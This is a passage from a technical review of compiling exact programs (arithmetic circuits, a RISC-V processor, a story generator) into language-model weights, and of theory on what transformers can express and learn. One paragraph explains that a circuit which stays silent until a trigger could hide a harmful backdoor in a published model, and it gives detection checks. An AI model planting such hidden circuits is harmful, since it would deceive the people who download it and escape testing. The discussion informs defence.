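| Sum in mid-sentence, after which the text continues, 50 cases | 26.0 | 98.0 | 42.0 | 100.0 |
| School word problems (GSM8K), 1,319 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge), 1,172 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro), 1,000 | 27.7 | 27.6 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

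The abstract gives higher arithmetic scores, 99.17 and 100 per cent, but these count only the digits written while the circuit is active. After the circuit finishes, Granite sometimes adds a decimal part to a correct whole number, and counting these additions as errors lowers its score to 90.75 per cent. The circuit's own remaining mistakes in Granite come from rounding and disappear when the circuit alone runs with 32-bit numbers.

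The language results are convincing for models of this size. For each reasoning and long-text test, Sah decided in advance how large a loss would count as harm, between 0.75 and 3 percentage points, and the results statistically ruled out a loss that large. The circuit also stayed inactive on all 10,534 texts that contained no calculation it was built for, including dates, code and sums with decimals. However, exact arithmetic raised scores on the word problems by only about one point. Most of the errors there probably come from setting up the wrong calculation.

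The comparison with ordinary training is weaker. Sah fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and they reached 42.2 and 61.7 per cent. But the same results list the unmodified Qwen at 73.7 per cent, compared with 47.3 in the main test. By the higher figure, training on arithmetic made Qwen worse at it, which suggests a badly tuned baseline more than a limit of fine-tuning.

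A circuit has to write numbers in the token format that the language model normally processes. Granite's vocabulary groups digits in blocks of up to three, so 12345 normally appears as two or three tokens. An early circuit wrote one digit per token, and Granite's score on a set of 60 word problems fell from 68 to 37 per cent. The circuit had computed the right number in 18 of the 19 newly failed problems, but Granite processed these numbers incorrectly because numbers written that way were rare in its training data. The final version groups the digits in threes from the right, which eliminates the loss.

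This preprint, dated November 2026, is by a single independent researcher, Sah, who says that the accompanying scripts check constants and numerical examples but don't verify the proofs. The circuits are fixed, with no instructions to read and no loops, so a new operation requires a new compilation. Sah built a separate circuit for division, which was right on all 10,000 test cases with 32-bit numbers but on only 56 per cent with the 16-bit numbers that the host models use.

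### Qwenputer, a processor in front of Qwen

In *Qwenputer*, Agrawal (October 2026) added a general-purpose computer to the same Qwen model. A compiler computed the weights of 11 new layers, which come before Qwen's original 32 and emulate a 32-bit RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open instruction set that real chips use, so ordinary compilers can produce programs for it.

Agrawal uses Gated DeltaNet in the opposite way from Sah, as a memory that never forgets. Each head keeps a matrix $S$, and every token changes it according to a key $k$ and a value $v$:

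$$S_t = \alpha S_{t-1} + \beta\,k\,(v - \alpha S_{t-1}^\top k)^\top$$

The gate $\alpha$ controls how much of the old content remains, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the new value replaces it. In normal use both lie between 0 and 1 and the keys overlap, so the memory stores values only approximately. Agrawal sets both to 1 and makes each key one-hot. The term $S_{t-1}^\top k$ is then the old content of one row, and the update subtracts it and adds the new value. If a row holds 7 and the program writes 4, the update adds −3, so the row holds exactly 4 and a one-hot query can read it back.

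Unlike Percepta's interpreter, Qwenputer therefore doesn't have to search a trace for the latest entry, and its memory stays the same size however long the program runs. It can't run programs that need more memory than that.

Qwenputer still generates tokens as it computes. One token gives the memory row, the next gives the value, and a third ends the instruction. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the project's documentation, C programs average 1.0 to 1.55 tokens per instruction, so many instructions evidently need only one.

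Agrawal reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V test suite, that programs give the same results on it as in the emulator QEMU, and that it ran 18 million instructions without error while working only from its own outputs. It can run C and MicroPython, though "a bit slowly". Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* reports that it runs the 1993 game Doom "very slowly". The model is 18.8 GB, about twice the size of plain Qwen, and fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

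Qwen needed no extra training to use the processor. It had already learned to write tool calls, a fixed format for asking outside software to do something. In Qwenputer, the compiled layers carry out the request and write the reply in the format Qwen expects. A small program called RvChat loads the processor's software into the recurrent memory and keeps the processor's tokens out of Qwen's own layers. On three sets of arithmetic problems, the percentages correct were:

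| Problems | Qwen alone | Qwenputer | Qwen with a Python tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large divisions | 72.5 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Large multiplications | 55 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Longer mixed multiplications and divisions | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |

Each set has only 40 problems, as PyTorchKR notes, so a 2.5-point difference is one problem. The processor and the Python tool perform equally well here.

### Compiling a trained network

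A processor in the weights can in principle run any program that fits in its memory, including another neural network. Agrawal's follow-up, QwenPU, adds a unit for vector arithmetic and runs a story generator with 260,000 weights. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, calculate that Qwen needs about 25,000 tokens to produce each letter of the story. At 100 tokens per second, one letter would take about four minutes.

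Chawla and Dhiman skip the processor and compile the story generator's own calculations into layers, so that one pass through the layers produces one letter. The difficulty is precision. The 16-bit format that Qwen uses represents whole numbers exactly only up to 256, and above that it rounds 301 to 300. An ordinary network's sums would soon go wrong. They therefore trained a new generator under restrictions that prevent this. Its weights are small whole numbers, each neuron outputs only 0 or 1, and no neuron's input sum $z$ can vary over a range wider than 511. Two ReLU units can then reproduce a neuron with threshold $\theta$ exactly:

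$$\text{ReLU}(z-\theta+1) - \text{ReLU}(z-\theta)$$

The subtraction layer used this same pair to test for positive numbers. If $z$ can go too far above the threshold, the compiler uses the mirror image of the pair, which tests whether $z$ is below the threshold.

The generator reads the last 16 characters and eight memory tables, which record what followed the current few characters the last time they occurred. The tables sit in Gated DeltaNet layers with the same settings as in Qwenputer. The circuit occupies 40 layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. In tests on runs of 300 characters, it produced exactly the same text as a separate integer version of the generator. It writes 85 to 90 characters per second if the software skips Qwen's layers during a story.

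The restrictions made the generator worse. It needs 1.145 bits per character to predict unseen stories, against 0.894 for the generator that QwenPU runs, and the characters and objects in its stories become inconsistent after a few sentences. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, while Qwen3.5-0.8B alone takes up less than 2 GB in the same number format.

The inner weights in LM² come from training, but the compiler translates them exactly. Tracr-Injection, a method that Vergara-Browne and Soto published in 2025, instead installs the program by training. According to Sah, it sets aside part of a pretrained model's residual stream and distils the compiled program into the model by training it to reproduce what the program computes. This avoids most of the obstacles above, because training automatically adapts the program to normalisation and rotated positions. But the translation is no longer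 guaranteed to be exact, because a distilled program could drift to a different internal representation, as Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting program did.

### Is it better than a tool call?

An ordinary tool call is much simpler. In Sah's tests, an external Python program got all 1,200 problems right, with no change to the model's weights.

Sah mainly argues for using the circuit where running outside code is forbidden or risky, such as in isolated or regulated systems. The circuit only adds and multiplies, so unlike a model that can start Python, it can't be tricked into starting something harmful. It also produces answers mid-sentence without pausing generation. Chawla and Dhiman add that a built-in component is distributed with the model, so there is no separate service to maintain.

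For the two larger systems, these advantages are smaller than they sound. Qwenputer needs RvChat and LM² needs a program that decides when to start a story, so both still depend on software outside the weights. A sandbox already isolates Python from the rest of a computer, and a processor that doubles the model's size and runs slowly is a poor substitute for that. Chawla and Dhiman concede that a separate small model could also run locally, would be easier to update and might need fewer resources, but they didn't compare the two. I see no practical case for LM² yet and only a narrow one for Qwenputer.

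Installing a circuit this way also creates a security risk. Sah's circuit contributes exactly zero until the right input appears, so ordinary tests can't detect it, and someone could hide a harmful circuit in a published model in the same way. Sah recommends checking a model's dimensions against the official ones and looking for blocks of weights with no connection to the rest.

### What the pretrained weights contribute

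In these systems, exact memory, conditional jumps and six-digit arithmetic work in the layer types of models that people download and use, at 16-bit precision with the exceptions above. This removes much of the justified doubt about whether the simplified transformers in earlier proofs were relevant to real models.

These installed machines are not evidence that pretraining had produced anything similar. Sah adds coordinates to the existing layers, while Qwenputer and LM² add both coordinates and layers. All three leave the original matrices in place, apart from rescaling. A probe would find a program counter in Qwenputer's first 11 layers because Agrawal's compiler put it there. Agrawal says that unmodified Qwen doesn't keep exact values in its recurrent memory, and training it to predict text would do little to favor a gate fixed at 1 and one-hot keys.

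The pretrained weights supply the language around the calculation, including the tool calls. They also contain some method of doing arithmetic, since the unmodified Qwen solved nearly half of Sah's problems. The added circuit overrides that method's answers but doesn't show how the method works.

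## Judging what a construction shows about power and learnability

Several of the machines described so far come with a proof that transformers can run any program. The proofs rest on very different assumptions about precision, size and attention, and none shows that training would produce the weights.

### What to check in a construction

Brösamle and Eckstein compare their simulation of a Turing machine with three others, by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), Li and colleagues (2024) and Jiang and colleagues (2026). In the table, $t$ is the number of steps in a run and $T$ is the largest number of steps the transformer must handle. The entries omit constant factors.

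| Construction | Layers | Width | Bits of precision | Number of weights | Tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | fixed | $\log T$ | fixed | $t$ | hard |
| Li and colleagues | fixed | $\log T$ | fixed | $T(\log T)^2$ | $t \log t$ | soft |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | fixed | $T$ | fixed | exponential in $t$ | soft |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | $\log T$ | $\log T$ | $\log\log T$ | $(\log T)^3$ | $t$ | soft |

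Each transformer has to grow in some way to handle longer runs. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for runs of any length, which theorists call uniformity, but the numbers their transformer computes with need more bits as the runs grow. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed but tailor the position vectors to the problem, so the number of weights grows faster than the run. For a million steps, $T(\log_2 T)^2$ is about 400 million, while $(\log_2 T)^3$ is about 8,000. A network with more weights than the run has steps could store much of the computation in its weights beforehand, so it is weaker evidence about the architecture.

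Softmax with scaled-up scores can approximate hard attention, but the multiplier required depends on the gap between the best score and the next best. If that gap is $\beta$ after scaling, the attention weights over $n$ positions differ from those of hard attention by at most $2ne^{-\beta}$ in total. For a million positions, a multiplier of 20 keeps this error below 0.005 if the original gap is 1, but a gap of one millionth requires a multiplier of 20 million.

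Precision also determines whether a network can correct its own errors. Rounding away errors takes only a small MLP in the SUBLEQ machine and in Brösamle and Eckstein's transformer, where every entry should be −1, 0 or 1. If the entries can take as many values as there are tokens, the MLP has to grow in proportion to the context length.

The last check is how much the input encoding assumes. Binary position codes supply the addresses that many constructions need. This is a mild assumption, since Brösamle and Eckstein show that the rotary encoding of current models can provide such codes. Position vectors designed for one problem are a much stronger assumption, and so is an input that lists the parts of a problem in the order the algorithm will need them.

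### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no loops or intermediate tokens can only compute functions in the class TC0, if the precision of its internal numbers, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1. The limit holds because each layer only multiplies, divides and adds short numbers, which threshold gates can do in a fixed depth even for a sum over the whole input. A fixed number of such layers therefore also has a fixed depth.

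TC0 includes parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. One layer of gates tests whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on, and a final gate adds the results with alternating signs. For 1101, which has three ones, the sum is

$$1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$$

so the number is odd. The circuit has a fixed depth but needs another gate for every additional bit.

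Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, mention two problems that theorists believe lie outside TC0: evaluating a formula such as "(true and false) or true", and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. If the standard conjectures are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve either problem at every length, even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the input. This doesn't rule out a twelve-layer model that tracks the objects through twenty rearrangements.

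A small amount of extra depth helps. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton can track them, and Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a softmax transformer can imitate any finite automaton if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The transformer combines the rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand rearrangements take only ten rounds. A loop could also supply these rounds.

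According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), transformers with logarithmic depth can solve every problem in the class TC1, which includes deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected. With polynomial depth, they can compute everything an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time.

Intermediate tokens have a similar effect if there are enough of them. Abbe and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of tokens stays within TC0, whereas one that writes polynomially many can again compute everything computable in polynomial time. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly refine the resource requirements. Xu and Sato separate the depth of a computation from its size when they compare loops with chain of thought, and Brösamle and Eckstein lower the required precision to what real models have.

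### RASP-L and the tasks that generalize

Parity is well within TC0, yet trained transformers are notoriously bad at it. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary decoders on parity and tested them on longer strings. With five or more extra tokens, the models did no better than chance. On other tasks, the models showed strong length generalization, giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training.

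Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP meant to contain only programs that transformers can learn. Its programs use a causal mask, and their values are small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving an index. RASP allows such arithmetic, but a transformer that learned it from 20 positions would probably need different position vectors for 50. RASP-L also adds a way to take the minimum or maximum over the selected positions.

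Their conjecture is that a transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalize to longer inputs under the following conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at all lengths.
- The solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

They also propose a stronger rule of thumb, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data.

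| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | trained up to length 60, nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Copy a sequence without repeated tokens | yes | trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | yes | trained up to 35, strong at 50 |
| Find the most frequent token | yes | trained up to 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a sequence of two symbols | no | fails |
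| Add two numbers | no | no better than chance |
| Parity | no | no better than chance |
| Parity with a suitable scratchpad | yes | trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |

The language excludes arithmetic on positions, which only one of the two copying tasks requires. If no token repeats, a model can find the current token in the original sequence and copy the one after it. When tokens do repeat, as in "abaab", an "a" may be followed by either letter, so the model has to track how far it has copied.

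The scratchpad, a chain of thought in a fixed format, made parity learnable by removing the need for a loop inside the network. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each bit, as in "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0". The model then wrote "+ c − d +", starting with + for even and switching the sign after each letter that marks a 1. Each new token depends on only a few earlier ones. Finding the most frequent token already has a short program, and a scratchpad that needed a longer one made the results worse. Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to predict what a change of format would do, so these interventions are better evidence for it than the original division into easy and hard tasks.

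One experiment tests the effect of program length more directly. A transformer learned to tell whether all 20 bits of a string were 1, from examples in which the last five always were. The training data fitted both a rule that ignores those five bits and the shortest program, which searches the whole string for a 0. The trained model detected zeros among the last five bits with 100 per cent accuracy, as the shortest program would.

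The conjecture is hard to apply when a researcher can't find a short program for a task, because one may still exist, and Zhou and colleagues didn't define RASP-L precisely enough for anyone to prove that none does.

### C-RASP makes the conjecture provable

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is a smaller language built on counting. A program can check which symbol is at a position, count how many positions so far have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true and false values. For example, this program checks whether round brackets balance:

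```
opens    = number of "(" so far
closes   = number of ")" so far
bad      = closes > opens
bads     = number of positions so far where bad is true
balanced = (opens == closes) and (bads == 0)
```

For "())(", both bracket counts end at 2, but the first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The count of bad positions is therefore 1, so the program rejects the string.

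*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that a fixed-precision transformer of depth $k$ can recognise a language exactly when a C-RASP program of depth $k$ exists for it. Parity has no C-RASP program. The circuit above needs a new comparison for each possible number of ones, but a C-RASP program has a fixed number of lines and no operation for remainders.

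Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connect such programs to learning. They define a "limit transformer", a mathematical object with one set of weights for all input lengths. It can use positions only through a pattern that repeats with a fixed period and through relations between positions within a fixed distance of each other. For each length $n$, their idealised learner considers transformers that accept inputs up to length $n$ and keeps those that are correct on all inputs up to length $n/2$. From these it chooses one with nearly the smallest penalty, where the penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and attention between distant positions.

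Huang and colleagues prove that a limit transformer can compute a task if and only if the learner's penalty stays bounded and, from some $n$ onwards, its choice is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. They also show that C-RASP programs, including those in the extended version with the two permitted uses of position, translate into limit transformers. This supplies the proof that the RASP-L conjecture lacked, but for a learner that nobody uses, since gradient descent doesn't minimise this penalty. The theorem also gives no bound on how large $n$ has to be.

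The predictions nevertheless hold up well in ordinary training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports experiments on regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata recognise. Models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols kept high accuracy up to 500 if the language had a C-RASP program, while accuracy on the other languages fell steadily with length. The pattern was the same across random seeds.

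The theory also limits what chain of thought can achieve. Kraus and colleagues prove that if C-RASP with positions can generate a chain of thought for a task from a fixed set of tokens, the task is in TC0. Parity has such a chain of thought. For the input 1101, the program writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping once it has written more words than there are ones in the input, and the last word is the answer. Evaluating formulas and tracking five objects have no such chain of thought if the usual conjectures hold. Writing a chain of thought still makes those problems expressible, but without the same guarantee of generalizing to longer chains.

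One obstacle is that the trace-writing machines depend on finding the latest entry for a memory cell. Kraus and colleagues avoid this by giving every cell its own token and recording changes instead of values. In the subtraction program, the log for b would contain 7→4, 4→1 and 1→−2. Here b changes once to and once away from both 4 and 1. It changes to −2 but not away from it, so −2 is the current value, and a model can find this by counting. With an unlimited supply of cell tokens, this format can simulate any Turing machine and still satisfies a version of the theory.

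In the experiments, models trained from scratch on chains of thought failed to generalize to longer cases of parity, formula evaluation and rearrangement, and the new formats improved the results. For formulas, however, the extra tokens in the input mark the order of evaluation, so the input already contains part of the solution.

### Solutions that training misses

Shaw and colleagues compared three parity programs written in ALTA, the looped language they used for their SUBLEQ interpreter. The first two process the string one position per layer, combining each bit with the result from its left neighbour. For the string 1, 0, 1, the results are 1, 1, 0. One program finds the neighbour by absolute position and the other by relative position. The third counts the ones and looks up whether the count is odd.

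All three programs are correct at the lengths they were compiled for, so Shaw and colleagues tested how much of each program a training set of strings up to length 20 would determine. They removed every rule, and every condition within a rule, that made no difference on those strings. Only the program with relative positions still worked on lengths 21 to 40. The absolute version failed because it had no information about the new positions, and the counting version failed when a string had more ones than any in the training set. They also trained MLPs to reproduce each program's intermediate values layer by layer, with the attention weights already compiled. The trained networks succeeded and failed in the same cases as the reduced programs.

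When trained only on questions and answers, however, every variant of the model behaved like the counting program, including looped models with enough layers to learn the relative-position program. They could handle some longer strings, but not strings with more ones than appeared in their training data.

The models seem to learn the solution that needs the fewest layers, even though the counting program has 31 rules and the reduced relative-position program has 7. This is evidence against a general preference for short programs, but it doesn't contradict the RASP-L conjecture, which measures program length in a language without loops and predicts that transformers will fail on parity.

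The same thing happened with SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Shaw and colleagues' program solves all of SCAN but needs up to 512 layers for the longest examples. Models with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers generalized poorly when trained on the answers, and adding layers didn't help.

Training can fail even on inputs of the same size as the training examples. In the path-star task, several arms of equal length radiate from a start node. The model receives the edges in random order, together with the start node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm. Frydenlund proved in 2024, using RASP, that a transformer can express the solution. Yet decoders trained in the standard way choose the arm no better than chance, even on a graph with only nine nodes.

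*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) traces this to the training signal. During training, the model receives the correct previous node at each step, so it can predict the next one by looking up a single edge. Only the first node after the start requires a search back from the target, and that one token isn't enough for the model to learn the search.

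Small changes make the task learnable, including masking some of the previous nodes, training on graphs of different sizes, and asking for a random node on the arm instead of always the last. Each change gives the model shorter versions of the search to learn from. Frydenlund therefore rejects the earlier conclusion that next-token prediction can't teach planning. The successes are limited to small graphs, though. The experiments used at most five arms of up to 15 nodes, and all the methods got worse as the graphs grew.

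**The globality barrier.** Abbe and colleagues propose a more general measure of when training fails, called the globality degree. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, carry usable information about the answer. "Usable" means that the mutual information shrinks no faster than some power of $1/n$. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows.

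In Abbe and colleagues' main example, the model has to decide whether two given nodes are connected in a graph that is either one ring of $2n$ nodes or two rings of $n$ nodes. Any $n-1$ edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. A transformer of logarithmic depth can express the solution, but a model with 10 million weights failed to learn it within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached 7. For larger models, too, the amount of training needed grew rapidly with $n$. Abbe and colleagues also prove that gradient descent fails on a version with three rings, under assumptions that include random initial weights and limits on numerical precision.

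Parity shows how the globality barrier differs from the one in C-RASP. If the task is to find the parity of $k$ unknown positions among at least $2k$ bits, any $k-1 of those positions give no information about the answer, and the globality degree is $k$. The parity of the whole string can be determined from the token counts, so globality is not an obstacle, but generalizing to longer strings is difficult. The theories of Zhou and Huang assume that the model has learned its training data, so they don't cover the path-star and ring tasks, where the model hasn't learned it.

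A scratchpad can lower the globality degree. If a model writes the running parity after each bit, for example, every new token depends on only two others. But models that learned the ring task by writing out the path from node to node failed when the path was twice as long as in training. Models generalized much better when each step could attend only to the question and the previous state. With this restriction, models trained on additions of up to 10 digits could handle 18, and models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55.

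Brösamle and Eckstein saw a much larger effect in their summary-writing Sudoku models. One model, trained only on puzzles whose full trace had at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which needed between one and nine million tokens each. Hard Sudokus take longer than easy ones but need no more memory, so every segment looked much like those in training.

### How many examples a program needs

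Rizvi-Martel and colleagues try to turn the existence of a C-RASP program into a bound on the number of training examples. Their learner sets a network's weights at random, checks whether the network fits all the examples, and starts again if it doesn't. A large network computes the program if a certain number of its weights have the right values, whatever the others are. The fewer weights this fixes, the more likely a random network is to be correct, and the fewer examples are needed to eliminate the wrong ones. For a network with $L$ layers, width $d$ and $Q$ possible values per weight, the number of examples needed for an error rate below $\epsilon$ is at most on the order of

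$$\frac{L\,d\,\log Q}{\epsilon}$$

for a fixed program. An ordinary argument that counts all the weights gives $d^2$ instead of $d$.

The bound is an improvement but still loose. For the bracket program, it requires nearly 400 million examples for a network with 8 layers, width 512 and 16-bit weights to get below a 1 per cent error rate, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is zero. The learner is also nothing like gradient descent, and the paper reports no experiments. Because the test strings come from the same distribution as the training strings, the theorem doesn't cover length generalization.

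### Is universality too cheap to predict anything?

Like transformers, looped ReLU layers and threshold units are universal, so a sceptic can reasonably object that a universality proof predicts nothing about what a transformer will learn. Membership in TC0 doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones either. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that Zhou and colleagues' tasks are all in TC0, but transformers generalize on only some of them.

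The reply is that a restricted language makes predictions that can fail. The existence of a C-RASP program for a task separates the successes from the failures in those experiments and in later ones on regular languages. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account its authors know, although it also lists unsolved problems. I find this reply convincing when the prediction depends on whether a program exists in the language. The evidence that shorter programs have an advantage is weaker, since ALTA's parity result goes against it when length is measured by the number of rules, and finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable.

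Even a successful prediction concerns only the answers a model gives. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a trained model's weights or internal workings resemble those of a compiled program.

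## Recovering programs from small trained transformers

One way to find out whether a trained transformer runs a RASP-like program is to decompile it, which means using its weights to produce a program that gives the same answers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. Huang also led the 2024 work on limit transformers, which predicts when a model will handle longer inputs but not what happens inside it. If a model handles longer inputs because it runs a short program, it should be possible to extract that program and read it.

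The models use the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that adds a learned vector for each position. Each model has one, two or four layers and at most 256 dimensions, and learned a single task.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The target language, D-RASP ("Decompiled RASP"), keeps the main operations of RASP but makes them work as they do in a real transformer. A program starts with `token` and `pos`, which hold a one-hot vector for the symbol and for the position. In RASP, `select` marks each pair of positions as true or false. In D-RASP it gives each pair a score, using a matrix $A$ that is part of the program:

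$$\alpha_{ij} = q_i^\top A\, k_j$$

The `aggregate` operation sums one or more of these score tables, applies softmax, and averages a variable using the resulting weights. Element-wise operations again correspond to MLPs, and `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to produce scores for the next token. Without `pos`, and with rounded values and suitably restricted matrices, D-RASP can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

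The translation begins with the input layer. Write $t_i$ and $p_i$ for the one-hot token and position vectors, and $E$ and $P$ for the embedding tables. The residual stream at position $i$ is then $E t_i + P p_i$, and the attention score of a first-layer head, leaving out the constant scale, splits into four terms:

$$t_i^\top (E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top W_Q^\top W_K P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top W_Q^\top W_K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top W_Q^\top W_K P)\, p_j$$

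Each term becomes one `select` statement. For an alphabet of 26 letters, the matrix in the first term is a 26-by-26 table of how strongly each letter attends to each other letter, whether the residual stream has 16 dimensions or 256. It also doesn't matter that the directions of a trained residual stream have no labels, because rotating the stream changes $E$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but the rotation cancels out of their product.

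The head's output is an average of token vectors and an average of position vectors, each multiplied by a fixed matrix, so the program gains two variables. The MLP adds more variables. Huang and colleagues prove that repeating this layer by layer gives a program that computes exactly the same function as the transformer.

Layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation. No fixed matrix can do this, so the proof's one assumption is that a constant could replace the standard deviation. Baroni and colleagues had found in 2025 that fine-tuning can make this replacement work in trained language models with little loss. Huang and colleagues instead leave the model's weights unchanged, fit the constants, and check whether the model still gives the same answers.

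The exact program is unreadable because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds an averaged version of every existing variable, so the four heads together multiply the number of variables by five. The MLP, treated as a separate function of each input, doubles that number. The two starting variables become 20 after one layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` statement for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer alone adds about 16 million lines. In total, a one-layer model with four heads per layer translates into 56 lines, and a four-layer model into 16,201,616.

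### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues next remove every connection that the model can do without. They give each connection a gate. When a gate is closed, the component at the receiving end gets a constant vector, the same for every input and position, so no information passes. Training adjusts the gates and the constants together to minimise

$$\text{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of open gates})$$

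The first term measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and $\lambda$ determines how much agreement to give up for a shorter program. This pruning is close to activation patching, except that the replacement value is a learned constant instead of a value from another run. To avoid writing out 16 million lines, Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs. They then unfold only the remaining connections into separate paths and prune the individual query–key terms.

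They also try to give each remaining part a name from a small library. For attention matrices, the library includes `k==q`, which matches equal values, and `k==q-1`, which picks the previous position. For MLPs, it includes a function that turns an average into a one-hot vector marking its largest entry. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read. If nothing fits an MLP, they plot its outputs for sample inputs.

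Decompilation counts as successful if the program agrees with the original model on at least 90 per cent of inputs up to length 150. The two agree on an input if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. The shortest program that passes is chosen.

The library explains only 34 per cent of the `select` statements, 30 per cent of the `project` statements and 19 per cent of the MLPs in the published programs. A recovered program is therefore often a few lines of code with some tables or plots that a person has to interpret. Where an original MLP takes several variables as input, Huang and colleagues try to train a separate MLP for each variable and add up the results, so some lines describe a substitute with the same effect as the original MLP.

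Average agreement is still 95 per cent after the last step. Two of the published programs fall below the threshold when library entries replace their operations, one from 92 to 80 per cent and the other from 94 to 86 per cent. For both tasks, a model with a different architecture gave a program that stays above 90 per cent.

### Reading the recovered programs

The program for finding the most frequent letter in a string has three lines. In simplified notation:

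```
freq       = aggregate(uniform attention, token)
logits     = project(freq, inp == out)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

For "aba" between a start marker and a separator, the first line gives a share of 0.4 for "a" and 0.2 each for "b" and the two markers. The second line passes the letters' shares to the output and ignores the markers, so "a" scores highest. The program uses neither the MLPs nor the positions. Huang and colleagues recovered it from both the one-layer model with 56 lines and the four-layer model with 16 million.

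Copying a sequence in which no token repeats takes two rounds of attention:

```
s1     = select(pos, pos, k == q-1)
prev   = aggregate(s1, token)
s2     = select(prev, token, k == q)
next   = aggregate(s2, token)
logits = project(next, inp == out) + bias towards the end marker
```

The first two lines label each position with the token before it. The third compares the current token with those labels, and the fourth fetches the token at the matching position. For the input 14, 6, 9, the run looks like this:

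| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| `prev` | – | start | 14 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 6 |
| Attends to | | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Output | | | | | 14 | 6 | 9 | end |

At position 5 the current token is 14. Position 2 has the label 14, so the head attends there and copies the 6. A special rule starts the copy by making the separator attend to the token after the start marker. At position 7 the head finds only the separator, and the bias in the last line produces the end marker.

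The second round of attention is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. A head in an earlier layer supplies the labels it needs. Olsson and colleagues described such heads in language models in 2022, and Zhou and colleagues proposed the same method for this task when they formulated the RASP-L conjecture. Huang and colleagues' procedure found this method automatically in a two-layer model with one head per layer, and the extracted program agrees with the model on 94 per cent of inputs. This is the strongest result in their paper, because theorists had written the program down before anyone extracted it.

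The model for brackets nested up to four deep had to report, at each step, which symbols may come next. Its program also starts by averaging over everything so far. After four opening brackets, the start marker has a share of 0.2 and the opening brackets have 0.8. The MLP allows another opening bracket only if

$$\text{share of opening} - \text{share of closing} < 4 \times \text{share of start marker}$$

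It forbids a fifth because 0.8 is not less than 0.8. As in the RASP histogram, the start marker turns averages back into counts, though nobody told the model to use it this way. The models for depths 2 and 12 use more complicated versions that attend unequally to opening and closing brackets.

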